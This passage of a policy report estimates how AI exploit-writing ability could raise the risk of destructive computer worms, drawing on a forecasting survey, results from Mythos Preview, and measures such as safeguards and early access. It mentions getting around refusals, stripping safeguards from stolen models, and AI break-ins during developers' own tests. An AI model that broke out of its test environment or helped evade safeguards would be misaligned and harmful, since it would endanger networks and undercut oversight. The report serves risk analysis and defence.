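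In an invented example, 1,000 people could release a destructive worm, each has a 0.01 percent chance of doing so in a given year, and the worm would cause $10 billion of damage. The chance that none of them attacks that year is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or 90.5 percent, so the chance of at least one attack is 9.5 percent and the expected damage is $950 million. Then AI raises the number of capable people to 10,000.

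| Capable attackers | Average number of attacks a year | Chance of at least one | Expected damage from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | $0.95 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | $6.3 billion |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | $10 billion |

AI adds about $5.4 billion a year in expected damage, which is the $6.3 billion total minus the $0.95 billion baseline. The total is only 6.6 times the baseline, although the number of attackers grew tenfold, because the formula includes only the first attack of each year. The total therefore can't exceed the damage from one worm, however many attackers there are. With 10,000 attackers, about a quarter of years would have two or more attacks, and the formula omits the damage from the extra ones.

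If every attack did a full $10 billion of damage, the total for all attacks would grow tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti stop at the first attack because that attack would change the chances of another in ways they cannot predict. People might rush to patch their computers, as they did after the early worms, or other hackers might copy the attack.

The example also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same AI model, it may lead them to the same flaw, and one patch could then stop them all. In that case the chance of at least one attack would be lower than 63 percent, but many attacks could happen in the same year.

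### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, who were either experts in cybersecurity and AI or superforecasters, people who had scored highly in tournaments for predicting world events. They paid participants about $700 each on average. Everyone received a 16-page summary of the evidence, without the researchers' own estimates.

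Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. A second round that winter covered only capability and willingness, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered it.

The main questions were about how the risk would change if AI passed a threshold called Elite Exploit Uplift. AI would meet this threshold if a study at the end of 2025 found that access to leading AI models enabled 25 percent of professional hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to find flaws and write elite exploits. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

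| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, baseline | About 12% | 5% |
| The same, if AI passes the bar | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI passes the bar | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups therefore expected the risk to rise by a factor of about three to five. The dollar amounts are less believable. Halstead and Righetti reject the baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. They put more weight on their risk model, which produced the $1 billion to $10 billion increase.

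Estimates of the total risk were broadly similar, but people reached them for very different reasons. The superforecasters gave a 90 percent chance that at least one criminal gang or similar group would be willing to release a worm, while the experts gave 60 percent and Halstead and Righetti gave 4 percent. For the most capable states, the experts' median estimate was 35 percent and the superforecasters' was 5 percent.

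These differences have a large effect on the formula's result. Multiplying each group's median answers, as in the table of attackers above, gives a baseline chance of an attack each year of 38 percent for the experts and 26 percent for the superforecasters, compared with 4.2 percent for Halstead and Righetti. This is only a rough check, since the researchers ran simulations over the full range of answers. But the experts' figure is hard to reconcile with history. Most of it comes from the most capable states, which would have to release a destructive worm about every three years, and NotPetya is the only known case in more than two decades. A single different answer could also easily shift a median of four people.

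Halstead and Righetti list several other weaknesses. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the research. Most questions were conditional on something that might never happen, so nobody can score the answers. Respondents could not discuss their reasons with one another.

The model also has a limited scope. It leaves out botnets, spying, physical sabotage, and worms that use AI to change their own code after release, so it does not cover programs like the Toronto team's AI worm. It counts only financial losses, so it leaves out harm to patients when a hospital's computers stop working.

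### Do newer models meet the bar?

In the first round, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach the threshold around 2030 and the median expert around 2032. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because AI models got much better at writing exploits in early 2026.

Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of Firefox flaws to exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, announced two months later, did so 181 times. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. On that trend, an ordinary leading model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November.

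Halstead and Righetti found no published Mythos exploit that met every condition for an elite exploit. One gave full remote control of FreeBSD computers without any user action, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than the required 10 million machines. Eight others gave full control of Windows, but only to someone who already had some access to the computer.

The bar also concerns what people can do with a model. Specialists with large computing budgets produced the Mythos results, so they are only indirect evidence of what a lone professional could do in three months. But Anthropic expects the expertise needed to write exploits to "drop significantly" as models of this level become more common.

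Limited access is the other obstacle. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, and its public counterpart, Fable, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti therefore do not think AI has passed the bar, but they cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would.

It is uncertain how long that gap will last. Lawfare describes an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was competitive on structured security tasks with leading American models released about two months earlier, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.2, beat Claude Opus in a comparison by researchers at Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. It adds that Anthropic expects many other companies to have Mythos-class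 models within six to twelve months. If one of them releases such a model openly, the survey's scenario will be close to reality several years before the median respondent expected it.

### What each measure would prevent

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on hosted models | Attacks by less skilled people using a company's model | Attacks with open-weight or stolen models |
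| Early access for defenders | Attacks on flaws that defenders find and fix in time | Attacks on devices that nobody patches |
| Updates that install by default | Worms like WannaCry, which use a flaw that has a patch | Zero-days and stolen passwords |
| Isolated testing | Accidental break-ins during a developer's own tests | Deliberate attacks |
| Compulsory incident reports | Repeats of an attack or accident | The first one of its kind |

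Halstead and Righetti's survey covered the first two measures in the table. Respondents assumed that AI had passed the bar, and compared each measure with releasing the model openly and without safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each measure would lower the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

**Safeguards on hosted models.** Under this policy, people can use the model only through the developer's servers, and the model refuses to find flaws or write exploits. The survey described safeguards that five testers could not find a general way around in a week, but ten testers could in two months. Respondents expected the safeguards to hinder hobbyists and lone professionals most. Several worried that a skilled group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. They also pointed out that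 a company cannot easily tell a criminal from a legitimate researcher, so refusals hold back defenders too.

More seriously, respondents had to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. GLM-5.2 shows that this is false. A hacker refused by one company's model can now use a capable open-weight model instead, so the survey probably overstates what safeguards on hosted models achieve by themselves. These safeguards can still give defenders time whenever the best hosted models are well ahead of the open ones.

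An early-access policy would give four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers an unrestricted model four months before its open release. Many respondents thought four months was too short because defenders have so much software to check. Some added that the open release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti's own analysis also suggests that four months is too short. They expect defenders to gain most after six to twelve months, when new software that AI has already checked replaces the old.

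Developers have since tried something similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from an AI policy think tank, counts Project Glasswing as a programme of this kind. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was planning a comparable release to a small group of companies. Unlike the survey's policy, Glasswing has no date for an open release, which removes one objection, but competitors may impose a time limit instead. The programme's backlog of reported but unpatched flaws also suggests that access to a model is less of a constraint than the number of people who can write and check fixes.

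**Updates that install by default** have the best historical evidence behind them, because automatic patching helped to end the wave of large worms in the 2000s. They also protect against human attackers, so the money is not wasted if AI worms never arrive. Patching speed matters more now. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos used recent Windows patches to build eight exploits, and that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2021 case in which attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Owners had patched 80 percent of the servers after ten days. That is fast by past standards, but it would leave a fifth of them open to an attacker who needed six hours to build an exploit.

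Many organisations delay patches on purpose, because an update can crash a system or require downtime. A faulty automatic update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and NotPetya reached its first victims through a malicious update to their accounting software. Installing updates by default therefore makes most sense for home computers and cheap devices, whose owners would otherwise not install them. A hospital may need a short delay to test updates first.

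Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto worm experiment, recommended in the eNCA interview that developers first study new models without an internet connection. He also wants an international body to set standards for training and containing them. Working isolation would have prevented the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. But those developers had meant to isolate their tests, so a rule requiring isolation would help only if somebody checked that the models were offline. The rule also wouldn't constrain a criminal who downloads a model.

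**Compulsory incident reports** would improve the numbers in every estimate above. Halstead and Righetti had to guess at willingness from a handful of old worms and at damage from incomplete company accounts. Papernot complained that outsiders learn only what AI developers choose to release, so researchers have to work out what a threat is before they can start on a defence. Reports cannot stop the first incident, and one that details an unpatched flaw could help attackers.

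The invented example also bears on Schneier's preference for emergency response. With 10,000 capable attackers, expected damage is $6.3 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the number of attackers cuts it to $3.9 billion, whereas backups that halve the damage from each worm cut it to $3.2 billion. With only 1,000 attackers, the two measures reduce damage by almost the same amount. Recovery therefore becomes more valuable relative to prevention as more people gain the ability to attack, because stopping half of them still leaves many who might succeed. This comparison leaves out the cost of each measure, for which nobody has published good figures.

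### One billion dollars or a hundred billion?

Even with a reliable estimate, a government or company would still have to decide when to act. Halstead and Righetti found little agreement on when that should be. California's SB 53, a law that makes leading AI developers publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm. OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic harm.

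Past worms show how far apart those amounts are. WannaCry's damage, at $1 billion to $4 billion, would roughly meet California's figure, and NotPetya's, at about $10 billion, would be about ten times that figure. Only the estimated worst case for 2017 comes close to OpenAI's figure, and it never happened. A company that acted only on harms of $100 billion could treat a repeat of the most damaging worm attack on record as an ordinary misuse problem, while one that acted on every $1 billion harm might restrict a model that also helps thousands of defenders.

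The two thresholds also specify the size of an event but not how likely it must be. The median expert thought that passing the bar would raise the yearly chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion from about 12 to 41 percent. Damage of $10 billion is well above California's amount. Whether passing the bar would meet OpenAI's threshold depends on how likely a $100 billion worm must be for the company to say that a model "could" cause one. A threshold that combined size with probability, such as $1 billion of added expected damage a year, would avoid this problem, but it would rest on estimates as uncertain as the ones in this survey. Halstead and Righetti leave the question of acceptable risk to later work.
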